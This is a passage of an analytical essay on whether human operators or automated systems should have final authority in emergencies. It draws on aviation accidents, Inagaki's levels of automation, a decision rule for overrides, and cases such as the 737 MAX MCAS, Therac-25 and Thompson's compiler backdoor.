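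The case therefore supports machine authority less straightforwardly than the commission's sentence suggests. The operators overruled an automatic system that had responded correctly, but they did so because they trusted another piece of equipment, the panel. The emergency pumps followed a simpler rule. They started when pressure fell below a set value, whatever the cause, so they didn't depend on a diagnosis that a misleading light could distort. Within weeks, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plants with similar reactors that operators should not override automatic safety systems unless leaving them on would make the plant unsafe. Like the rule for TCAS, this instruction gives the machine priority but allows the operator an exception.

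### Two pilots who let the machine land

Garmin's Autoland, a system for light and small business aircraft, is designed to take over when the pilot can no longer fly. According to Mint's *In a world of drones and self-driving cars*, it picks an airport, contacts the controllers and lands the aircraft without help, and more than 2,000 aircraft now carry it. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically, for instance when the cabin loses pressure and the pilots do not respond as expected.

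Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged, sent controllers a synthetic voice message that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Buffalo River Aviation, which operated the aircraft, later explained that both pilots had put on their oxygen masks and stayed conscious, although the first news reports had assumed they passed out. The pilots could have taken back control, but they were surrounded by mountains and icing cloud and did not understand the fault, so they left the system on and watched it.

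The machine did not overrule anyone here, and one successful landing is weak evidence of how often later ones will succeed. The pilots' choice still helps show what an override is for. Lack of oxygen impairs judgment before a person notices it, so a pilot in a depressurised cabin is badly placed to judge his own fitness. A system that engages when cabin pressure drops doesn't rely on him to do so. These pilots also lost nothing under the arrangement, since they could still intervene.

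### Pilots who mean harm

An override that a conscious pilot can cancel cannot stop one who wants to crash. On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit while the aircraft was cruising at 38,000 feet. The co-pilot set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet and kept the door locked while the captain tried to break it down. The aircraft descended at about 3,500 feet a minute, and for the last 25 seconds the ground-proximity system repeated its "pull up" warning. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

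Normal law was working throughout but did not intervene, because the wings were level, the angle of attack was small and the speed was within limits. Hard limits protect against poor handling, so they did not stop a co-pilot who was flying competently towards a mountain. Only the ground-proximity system detected the danger, and it could only warn. An airliner version of Auto GCAS could in principle have stopped the descent, provided the co-pilot could not switch it off.

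Prosecutors now accuse another co-pilot of a similar intention. On 30 September 2026 flydubai flight FZ1073, a Boeing 737 bound for Tel Aviv with 174 passengers, most of them Israeli, diverted to Saudi Arabia. Three days later the Attorney-General of the United Arab Emirates said in WAM's *Planning, attempted terrorist act behind flydubai flight FZ1073 incident* (2026) that the co-pilot had attacked the captain with a crash axe and tried to take control. On 9 October the prosecutor added that the co-pilot had meant to fly into the passenger terminal at Ben Gurion Airport. The prosecutor's statement said he had confessed in the presence of his lawyer, according to an Associated Press report carried as The New Indian Express' *FlyDubai co-pilot intended to crash plane into Tel Aviv airport* (2026).

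These remain accusations. On 20 November, Khaleej Times' *India sends mutual legal assistance request to UAE* (2026) reported that Indian investigators were still waiting for documents from the Emirates. News coverage up to early December mentions no trial.

People saved the aircraft, though accounts differ on how. The Associated Press reported that the wounded captain managed to open the cockpit door, passengers overpowered the co-pilot, and two reserve pilots made an emergency landing. Hindustan Times' *Flydubai incident probe* reports that a pilot travelling on board noticed the door moving oddly and let himself in with the access code. On the Germanwings flight, the man inside the cockpit had been able to block that code.

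A hard limit on how far the pilot could lower the nose would have slowed the Flydubai dive. *Flydubai co-pilot attacks pilot with axe, UAE says*, a Reuters report carried by FBC News, cites tracking data showing a drop of about 16,625 feet in just over 30 seconds, or roughly 550 feet per second. If the aircraft was moving at 500 knots (about 840 feet per second), its path pointed some 40° below the horizontal. An A320's computers stop the pilot from lowering the nose more than 15°, so with that limit an aircraft at the same speed would have descended less than half as fast. That would have given the people in the cabin more time and thrown them about less. It would not have stopped a pilot who reached Tel Aviv and descended gently into a terminal, which the prosecutor says this one planned to do.

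### An autopilot that nobody aboard can switch off

In 2006, five years after hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center, Boeing patented a more drastic answer, an "uninterruptible autopilot" that no airliner has ever carried. It would cut off the cockpit controls during an attack when triggered by a switch, a signal from the ground or a sensor that detected someone forcing the cockpit door. It would draw power from a supply that nobody on board could reach, and then either land the aircraft or, as Mint describes, pass control to a pilot on the ground over an encrypted satellite link.

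The main objection, raised by Mint, is that a system that can shut out a hostile pilot can also shut out a good one if someone hacks it or a fault sets it off. Protective systems do sometimes act on bad data, as on Qantas Flight 72 and in the A320 software fault of 2025. The pilots on Flight 72 could still fly the aircraft once the false command had passed, but pilots wrongly locked out by the uninterruptible autopilot would have no control.

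How serious the objection is depends on numbers, and invented ones are enough to show which. Suppose a pilot tries to crash an airliner once in 100 million flights, and that the system would stop half of these attempts. Suppose also that one false lock-out in ten ends in a crash. The system then saves more aircraft than it destroys only if false lock-outs are rarer than

(0.5 × 1/100,000,000) / 0.1 = 1 in 20 million flights.

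Engineers do build equipment that fails less often than that, although this is hard to demonstrate in advance. But hostile pilots are so rare that even a small rate of wrongly overruling other pilots cancels the whole benefit.

This calculation doesn't suit hacking, because attackers don't strike at random. If every aircraft of a type uses a satellite link with the same weakness, one attacker could seize many of them on the same day, and would choose the worst moment. Encryption makes this less likely, but leaving out the link prevents it, since a hijacker would then have to board each aircraft. Auto GCAS avoids most of this danger because it needs no commands from the ground. It uses a stored map and the aircraft's position, it takes control for a few seconds, and the pilot can override it.

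A defence against hostile pilots cannot have the last of those properties, because a murderous pilot could cancel the system too. But if the person at the controls can't cancel it, a captain whose computers have gone wrong can't either. Sensors don't solve this, since both pilots might move the stick in the same way. Detecting an attack would also not have been enough on FZ1073. A system that locked the cockpit controls when the struggle began would have stopped the co-pilot, but it would also have locked out the reserve pilots who landed the aircraft safely, unless somebody on the ground had known to let them back in.

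Anyone overriding the pilots from the ground would need a view of the cockpit, the authority to act within seconds and protection against being deceived. The Indian Express opinion piece *Smit Machchhar’s heroism forces a rethink of cockpit safety*, named after the flydubai captain, attributes the absence of ground override from airliners partly to the fact that no regulator has been willing to say who would control it. That person would have final authority over the flight, but would see less than the pilots and be just as capable of error or malice.

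## The case for dividing authority by situation

Auto GCAS takes control of an F-16 for a few seconds and then gives it back. Some engineers would extend this arrangement to other dangerous work. They think neither the operator nor the machine should always have final authority, because a rule that works when a pilot has ten minutes to think may get him killed when he has two seconds.

### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

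Engineers at first treated the problem as one of dividing tasks between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what each does better. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reprints the list. According to it, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases, and exercising judgment. Machines are better at responding fast, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, computing, and doing many things at once. A designer could use the list to assign each function of a new system to whichever did it better.

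Sheridan (2014) wrote in *Automation as alien* that sensors and computers now clearly outperform people at many of the things Fitts listed as human strengths. His list also doesn't account for changes in ability. People tire after long hours and do worse under time pressure, so whether the person or the machine is better at a task can change during a single flight. Airline pilots already allow for this. They usually control both course and height themselves at take-off, often hand both to the automation in the cruise, and may take one of them back for the descent.

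Inagaki traces the idea of moving tasks back and forth between human and machine to a project that the US Air Force sponsored at the University of Illinois in 1974. The researchers wanted to use artificial intelligence in the cockpit, and they found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. They began to ask why a task should belong permanently to one or the other.

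To move tasks around, designers need a way to describe how much the machine does. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and introduced a scale of ten levels, which Sheridan later simplified:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the operator does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
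| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the operator if he asks |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the operator if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the operator |

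The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for authority. At level 5 the machine acts only with the operator's consent, while at level 6 it acts unless he vetoes the action, so it can proceed when he is confused, busy or unconscious. Inagaki therefore treats level 6 and above as breaking the principle that the operator must always have final authority, though an alert operator can still veto an action at level 6.

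A single level of automation is too crude for most systems. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting, and a designer can set a different level for each. TCAS, for example, almost fully automates the gathering and analysis of information, but it only advises on the decision and normally leaves the action to the pilot. A committee of the US National Research Council took a similar view of new air traffic control systems. It favoured extensive automation of gathering and analysing information, but thought that controllers should continue to make most of the decisions, especially the risky ones.

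Automating information can also affect a decision that formally belongs to the operator. If an engine catches fire during take-off, some airliners delay the fire bell until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed. The pilots still have full authority over the aircraft during that time, but they do not hear the bell.

The levels are more useful for describing who has authority than for predicting how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that such models may not describe operators in complex systems, and that their predictions often differ from what happens in real workplaces.

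### Inagaki's argument from time

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, has made the most detailed case for moving final authority as well as tasks. His main example is an engine failure while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway. The crew must either stop or take off with the remaining power. They should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, which varies with its weight, the length of the runway and other conditions. Once the aircraft has reached V1, they should take off because they may no longer have room to stop.

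The rule is simple, but the pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and pull back the thrust levers. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. In an example from BCA (2019), an aviation trade magazine, a pilot who begins stopping two seconds after V1 uses another 500 feet and runs off the runway.

Inagaki built a probability model of this decision that accounts for false alerts, pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and the harm from wrong and late decisions. He used it to compare the expected loss after an alert when the pilot has authority and when the computer does. He found that the pilot should decide far below V1, and that the computer should decide very close to V1 if uncertainty about whether the engine has failed might make the pilot hesitate. At speeds in between, the answer depends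 on the details.

Hesitation matters near V1 because the aircraft keeps accelerating while the pilot thinks. A decision that was right when the alert sounded may be wrong two seconds later, when the pilot acts on it. Inagaki calls his result a proof that this decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. The proof is about a model, so it applies to real take-offs only if the model's assumptions about pilots and sensors are realistic.

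Another approach is to help the pilot decide faster. The usual alert indicates that an engine has failed, and the pilot has to work out from the aircraft's speed whether to stop or go. According to Inagaki's model, a pilot could keep authority throughout only if the display showed a direct instruction to go or abort. But in experiments Inagaki ran with two colleagues, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority moved between pilot and computer.

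Even a pilot who has chosen the right action can run out of time. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, when its ground-proximity warning sounded. The pilot pulled up hard and applied full thrust but did not retract the speed brakes, wing panels he had extended earlier to descend faster, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki (2005) argues in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* that retracting them automatically could have prevented the crash. Hardly any situation calls for speed brakes and full thrust together, so the computer could safely have treated the newer command as the one the pilot meant. Inagaki would let a machine take such life-saving actions without an order if the operator had approved them beforehand.

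He also warns against copying a rule from one kind of transport to another. A TCAS instruction comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, and pilots should respond within five seconds. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact, to a driver with far less training than an airline pilot. The case for automatic action is therefore stronger in cars.

### The decision rule

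Shortage of time is only one reason to give the machine authority. Rearranging the earlier inequality for choosing between operator and machine gives a more general rule, a threshold for *p*, the probability that the machine is right when the operator disagrees with it. If *M* is the loss when the machine wrongly prevails and *O* the loss when the operator wrongly does, the machine should prevail when

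*p* > *M* / (*M* + *O*).

*Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an analysis in the NASA archive, gives a way to choose whether a person or an automatic system should detect failures. The choice depends on the miss and false-alarm rates of both, the harm or benefit of each outcome, and how often failures occur.

Suppose that a danger arises once in 100,000 checks. A detector catches 99 per cent of dangers and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of safe checks. The operator wrongly denies 30 per cent of the real dangers it reports, and rightly denies 95 per cent of its false alarms. Ten million checks then give these results:

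| | Real dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 99 | 10,000 |
| Operator agrees with the alarm | 69 | 500 |
| Operator denies the alarm | 30 | 9,500 |

An alarm is right about 1 per cent of the time. When the operator denies it, the probability falls to

*p* = 30 / (30 + 9,500) ≈ 0.3%.

If *O* is 1,000 times *M*, the machine should prevail, even though the operator is right in 997 of every 1,000 disagreements. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, and *p* is above that. The 30 dangers that the operator would wrongly dismiss would do more harm than the 9,500 needless interventions. If *O* is only 100 times *M*, the threshold is about 1 per cent, which is above *p*, so the operator should prevail. The answer changes when *O* is about 320 times *M*.

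The answer also depends on the operator's accuracy. If he wrongly denied only 3 per cent of real dangers, *p* would fall to about 0.03 per cent, and he should prevail even if *O* were 1,000 times *M*.

The surroundings can matter even more. Suppose the same detector and operator move to a place where the danger arises once in 1,000 checks. Then *p* rises to about 24 per cent, and the machine should prevail as long as *O* is more than about three times *M*. Because the detector and operator are the same in both places, a fixed rule based on their general reliability would be wrong in one of the two.

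The rule explains why ground-collision avoidance and missile warning need opposite arrangements. If Auto GCAS takes over wrongly, the pilot loses a few seconds and perhaps an attack run, but if the pilot wrongly keeps control, he dies. If the second loss is 10,000 times the first, a takeover is justified when the machine has only a 0.01 per cent chance of being right. Because Auto GCAS waits until the last moment, its chance is far higher. It is still reasonable to let the pilot override it, because a pilot who actively cancels the recovery is conscious, which makes the machine less likely to be right.

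With missile warning, *M* is the harm of starting a nuclear war because of a false alarm. *O* is also enormous, but it includes only the harm that a prompt launch would have prevented, since the incoming missiles will land whatever the officer decides. If *M* is at least as large as *O*, the machine should prevail only when *p* is above one half, so the even odds that Petrov later gave his own alarm would not justify acting on it. He could also wait for the ground radar, while a pilot one second from the ground has no time to seek more evidence.

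### Who sets the numbers

The rule is only as good as the values people put into it. In the example, two engineers could agree on every error rate and still reach opposite conclusions because one thinks a missed danger is 200 times worse than a needless intervention and the other thinks it is 500 times worse. No test can settle which of them is right. The makers usually choose the value, while the operator and the public bear most of the consequences.

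How much authority a designer gives the machine also depends on the designer's aim. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated a nuclear plant's emergency procedure for a broken steam generator tube at automation levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6, which gives operators a limited time to veto the machine's action, had the shortest expected completion time, but level 7 was better for the operators' mental workload.

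Setting an alarm cautiously can also weaken the case for letting the machine prevail. Inagaki and Sheridan observe that engineers tend to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers. Suppose the detector in the example caught every danger but gave ten times as many false alarms. Then *p* would drop to about 0.03 per cent, and the operator should prevail even if *O* were 1,000 times *M*. That detector may still be better than the original for alerting an operator.

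A system's users can set some of the values themselves shortly before they need it. The Aegis combat system on warships has a manual mode, a mode that automates everything except pressing the fire button, and a fully automatic mode for attacks too fast for a person to handle. When the crew chooses a mode before an engagement, they are judging how *O* compares with *M* in the conditions they expect. Choosing at that point lets people with recent information make the judgment, but they can still be wrong about what is coming.

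The operator's error rates are just as uncertain. The 30 per cent in the example is invented, and measured rates vary with the task and the person.

### How the machine recognises the situation

Dividing authority by situation requires a way to recognise the situation. Inagaki describes three methods. The simplest is to shift authority when a defined event occurs, such as an aircraft coming too close to the ground. This works if engineers can define and detect the event, but it shows little about the operator's state. The second method measures the operator directly, for instance by heart rate or pupil size. Some operators would dislike constant monitoring, and a measurement may show that they need help only after they have begun to fail. The third uses a model of the operator to predict when they will need help, but accurate models are hard to build.

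Leaving the operator to ask for help avoids these difficulties but creates another. William Rouse, who worked on the early research, pointed out that people have the least attention to spare for requesting and supervising help when they most need it. Laboratory results are mixed. In one experiment that Inagaki reviews, people managed resources more efficiently if they chose when to switch on the automation. In others, computer control of the switch seemed better when the workload could change abruptly, and tired people were less likely to turn on the automation even when they were supposed to.

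A machine can also keep following a plan made for a situation that no longer exists. In 1994 an Airbus A330 took off from Toulouse on a test flight with the autopilot set to level off at 2,000 feet. The autopilot calculated its path while the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet a minute on both engines. After the crew reduced one engine to idle to simulate a failure, the aircraft could climb at only 2,000 feet a minute, but the autopilot kept raising the nose to achieve the climb it had calculated. The nose rose past 31° before the captain disconnected the autopilot, too late to prevent the crash.

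Inagaki and Sheridan examine what errors of recognition do to a system that helps a car driver. Suppose that the car in front brakes sharply and the driver does not respond. The machine has to recognise both the danger and the lack of braking. If it recognises the first 95 per cent of the time and the second 99 per cent, independently, automatic braking prevents the collision in

0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 94%

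of cases. (The percentages are invented, and the model assumes that the brakes themselves work.) A warning has to pass one more test, because the driver must respond in time. If he does so 70 per cent of the time, the figure falls to about 66 per cent. So automatic braking always prevents at least as many of these collisions as a warning, but it does more harm when the machine is wrong, since a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind.

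A machine that waits longer can collect more evidence and make fewer mistakes. Waiting makes a warning less useful, because the driver has less time to react, but it matters less for a system that can brake by itself. This is another reason why machines with the power to act can intervene later than machines that only warn.

Lane changes are harder for the machine to assess. To stop a driver from steering into the path of a faster car, it may have to infer the driver's intention before he turns the wheel, for example from more frequent glances in the mirror. It also needs a threshold for how close is too close, and no single threshold suits every driver's skill and attitude to risk.

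Drivers object to some interventions even when the machine is right. In simulator experiments by Inagaki and others, the system never misread the traffic or the driver. Participants readily accepted automatic braking. They did not fully accept a system that blocked a dangerous lane change, even though it was better at preventing accidents than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but resent being stopped from doing what they want. They propose a soft limit for lane changes, in which the steering wheel becomes stiffer but the driver can still turn it.

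With the stiff wheel, the driver and machine steer at the same time, which engineers call *shared* control. In *traded* control, the driver and machine take turns. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, treat the choice between the two as still under debate.

### Whether shifting authority confuses the operator

When authority can shift between the operator and the machine, the operator has to know which of them has it. The crew of Asiana Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013, did not know. As Sheridan recounts from the accident report, the pilot wanted to descend faster but selected an autopilot mode that began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle, which had been managing the engines, then switched to a mode that does not control airspeed. None of the three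 pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. With neither the crew nor the autothrottle controlling the speed, it fell until the aircraft struck the seawall short of the runway.

The operator and the machine may also compete for control. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya in Japan accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He knew which mode it was in but did not follow the right procedure to cancel that mode, and he kept pushing the nose down to land. The autopilot countered each push with a stronger command to climb, until the aircraft stalled and crashed.

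In both systems, the changes followed from the pilots' own inputs, some of them mistaken, and not from a rule like Inagaki's for shifting authority. But if trained crews lose track of changes they set off themselves, changes a computer makes are likely to be harder to follow. Inagaki gives the example of two conditions that differ only slightly. The operator believes one holds, the machine detects the other, and the machine does something the operator did not expect.

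A rule that reacts to small variations could pass control back and forth between operator and machine every few seconds. Inagaki cites an experiment in which a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance. Other studies found benefits as well as drawbacks, and occasional changes may keep operators in practice and alert.

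An announcement can reduce the operator's surprise when the machine acts on its own. Inagaki and two colleagues added a level 6.5 to the scale of automation, at which the machine announces what it is about to do and then acts immediately. The operator has no time to veto the action but at least knows why the aircraft is moving. Sheridan thinks developers also need a clear policy on who has authority and responsibility in which conditions. He doubts they can always define those conditions well enough, or say how long a machine should wait before it takes control.

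These difficulties favour a small number of transfers with obvious triggers. With Auto GCAS, an F-16 pilot has only one trigger to remember. A system that weighed his workload, the weather and his recent mistakes might choose the right moment more often, but he would find its actions much harder to predict.

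## The case that relying on a machine means trusting its makers

An F-16 pilot who relies on Auto GCAS relies on decisions its engineers made in advance. They chose the 5 g pull-up, the margin for map errors, and how late the system may start a recovery. When the system takes control, it carries out those decisions, whatever the pilot thinks at the time.

A machine's response to an emergency follows from its *specification* (a statement of what the system must do in which conditions), the program that implements it, and the choice of which faults to guard against. People settled all three before the emergency began, so anyone who relies on the response relies on those people's judgment.

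If relying on a machine means trusting its makers, anyone deciding whether to give it authority would want to know what those makers assumed, who checked their work, and whether they had any reason to hide a fault. The argument doesn't settle whether the operator or the machine should prevail, because makers sometimes judge better than operators.

A long record is good evidence that a machine is reliable, which may explain why people rely on lifts and pacemakers without knowing anything about who made them. But the record covers only the conditions that have arisen and the version of the machine that was in use. If either changes, people have to rely on the makers' judgment, whether or not philosophers would call this trust.

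### What a specification leaves out

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which its designers had not anticipated. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a mathematical proof that the program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

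Smith's reason is that every program is based on a model of the world. The designers of a system that gives patients drugs, for example, might assume that the body absorbs a drug in proportion to the patient's weight, and write the program on that basis. A proof of correctness shows that the program does what the specification requires, but the specification uses the same model, so the proof doesn't show that the model fits real patients. Models have to leave things out to be usable, but the machine still acts on the whole patient. Smith also describes traffic lights that detect vehicles by their metal and are timed for vehicles crossing at a normal speed. Bicycles often contain too little iron to trigger the lights, and he once saw a tractor only halfway across when the other road got a green light.

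*Engineering and Software Engineering* quotes a similar distinction made by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. He separated the "correctness problem" of building an engine that meets a specification from the "pleasantness problem" of whether we would like to have such an engine. Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety, thinks most of the danger lies in the second problem. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

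Many people also interpret a specification before it becomes a program. Smith imagines a public that wants peace, a president who takes this to mean a strong defence, and weapons designers who ask for radar monitoring. A technician then has to write a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. Even if each person does exactly what the previous one asked, the result may not be what the public wanted.

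Smith's argument shows the limits of proof, but it doesn't show that specifications usually fail. He notes that people learn how good a model is by acting on it, provided they can recover from small mistakes. Makers of traffic lights get many chances to learn this way, while makers of a system that launches nuclear missiles on warning may get none.

The software's definition of "landed" contributed to the accident of Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that was landing at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993. The A320 slows down on the runway partly with ground spoilers, wing panels that destroy lift and press the wheels down, and partly with reverse thrust from the engines. Both are dangerous in flight, so the designers programmed the aircraft to allow them only after it detected a landing. The spoilers required either a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each main landing-gear leg or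 wheels turning at more than 72 knots. Reverse thrust required the load on both legs.

The crew had heard a report of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so they flew faster than usual and kept the right wing low against an expected crosswind. But the wind had become a tailwind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left wheels about nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, with less than half of the 2,800-metre runway left. During those nine seconds the aircraft met neither condition for deploying the spoilers, because only one leg carried weight and the wheels were sliding on water and not spinning fast enough. The pilots could not deploy the spoilers or reverse thrust by hand. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people aboard died.

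The program did what its specification required. The Polish investigators attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions about the wind shear, but they also cited design features that limited the crew's use of the braking systems. The designers' caution was reasonable. In 1991 a thrust reverser had deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people aboard died. A looser test of whether the plane had landed would have helped at Warsaw but given less protection against a reverser deploying in flight.

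### From source code to the cockpit

Even a specification that fits the world has to reach the aircraft intact. Programmers write source code that people can read, and another program, the compiler, translates it into instructions for the machine. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a compiler could add something that no reader of the source code would find. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a trick with three steps:

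1. Alter a compiler so that, when it translates the Unix login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Alter it again so that, when it translates the source code of the compiler itself, it adds both alterations to the new compiler.
3. Delete the alterations from the source code and translate the clean code with the doctored compiler.

The new compiler still adds the secret password, though its source code shows no sign of it. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015). He pointed out that an assembler, a loader or even a chip's microcode could carry the same kind of trick.

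Thompson's conclusion is too strong as practical advice, since nobody could build an airliner that way. In a 2009 dissertation, David Wheeler described a partial defence. The compiler's source code is translated with a second, unrelated compiler, the result is used to translate the source code again, and the outcome is compared with the suspect compiler. A mismatch would reveal Thompson's trick unless the second compiler contained it too. This still means relying on people, but two independent groups would have to be dishonest in the same way to defeat the check. In safety-critical work, an honest mistake in a compiler is probably a greater danger than sabotage.

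The hardware also has to run the instructions correctly. High-energy particles from space can flip a stored 0 to a 1, especially at cruising altitude. Daniels (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among safety engineers, explains how his team guarded against this in the landing-gear system of the Airbus A380. The program kept three copies of critical data, one of them with every bit reversed. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could restore it from the other two, but this method works only for data that somebody has identified as critical.

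Testers choose which cases to try, and if they work only from the specification, they may miss what its writers missed. Testing also has statistical limits, since the worst failures are rare. Regulators then depend heavily on evidence from the makers. Thales, the French company that builds the A320's flight computers, says in *Thinking certification from the outset* that it gives the aircraft manufacturer proof that Thales equipment meets the regulations, and that the manufacturer obtains the certificate for the aircraft.

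Maintenance can undo good work done at any earlier stage. Airbus warns that if a mechanic loads an older version of the software, the crew can unknowingly lose a protection against running off the end of a runway. It compares the crew to a driver who wrongly believes the car has anti-lock brakes.

### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

Makers also decide how many independent safeguards protect people from a mistake. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three of them died. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993.

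The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons. It could also produce X-rays by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, which absorbed most of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam fired without the target in place, it could kill the patient. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The makers left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check that the machine was safe to fire.

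In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine typed the letter for X-rays by mistake, then quickly changed it to the one for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and part of the program missed any change made during that time. The machine then fired a strong beam at the patient without the target in place. It displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operators' manual did not explain, and indicated that the dose had been too low. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second overdose.

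The Therac-20's program contained the same flaw, but on that machine it only blew fuses because independent circuits stopped the beam. The flaw became much more dangerous when the makers removed that protection.

Another flaw caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. The program skipped a check of the turntable's position whenever a counter was at 0, and the counter returned to 0 each time it passed 255. An operator who pressed a button at that moment could fire the beam with the turntable in the wrong place.

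The manufacturer left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. It estimated a one in 100 billion chance that the computer would select the wrong energy. After early reports of injuries, it told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. Operators had the authority to stop a treatment, but they lacked the information to know when they should.

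The accidents fit Leveson's remark about requirements only if the lack of interlocks counts as an unsafe requirement. The programmer also made coding errors, and without them these overdoses would not have happened.

### The 737 MAX and the assumed pilot

Boeing based part of the 737 MAX's safety on a prediction about its pilots. The aircraft's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal tail when the angle of attack was too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

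Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so its engineers did not have to protect the system against a single faulty sensor. In choosing that rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and begin to counter it within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read 21° too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The false reading caused MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, to push the nose down repeatedly, and the captain countered it more than 20 times. The reading also triggered a stall warning and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays show different values. Neither pilot knew that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their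 manual. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, a false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

The assumption about pilots had some basis. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, faced the same fault, switched off the motor that moved the tail and reached their destination. But Boeing had evidence that the assumption was risky. According to a 2020 US congressional report, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation, and considered the result catastrophic.

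The FAA's approval process did not catch the problem either. The agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6° to 2.5°, and some of the officials responsible for pilot training did not learn of its wider role. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Boeing also had money at stake, because it had agreed to take $1 million off the price of each MAX sold to Southwest Airlines if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

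The redesigned function compares the readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and leaves the pilot enough control to counter it by pulling on the column. Boeing could have made these changes before the first crash, but airlines and pilots knew too little about the function to ask for them.

### The A320 elevator computer

A software update may remove one danger and create another. The A320's Elevator Aileron Computer (ELAC) turns commands from the pilot or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. Some years ago, Airbus updated the ELAC's software because several angle-of-attack probes could stick at once. The FAA ordered airlines to install the update, explaining that stuck probes could activate the stall protection when there was no danger. An airline that refused all updates would have kept this known fault.

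A later version, L104, was also meant to improve safety. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) describes it as a way to reduce loss of control by keeping more of the aircraft's protections available after other equipment fails. For instance, it kept them working after the loss of both Flight Augmentation Computers, which help control the rudder.

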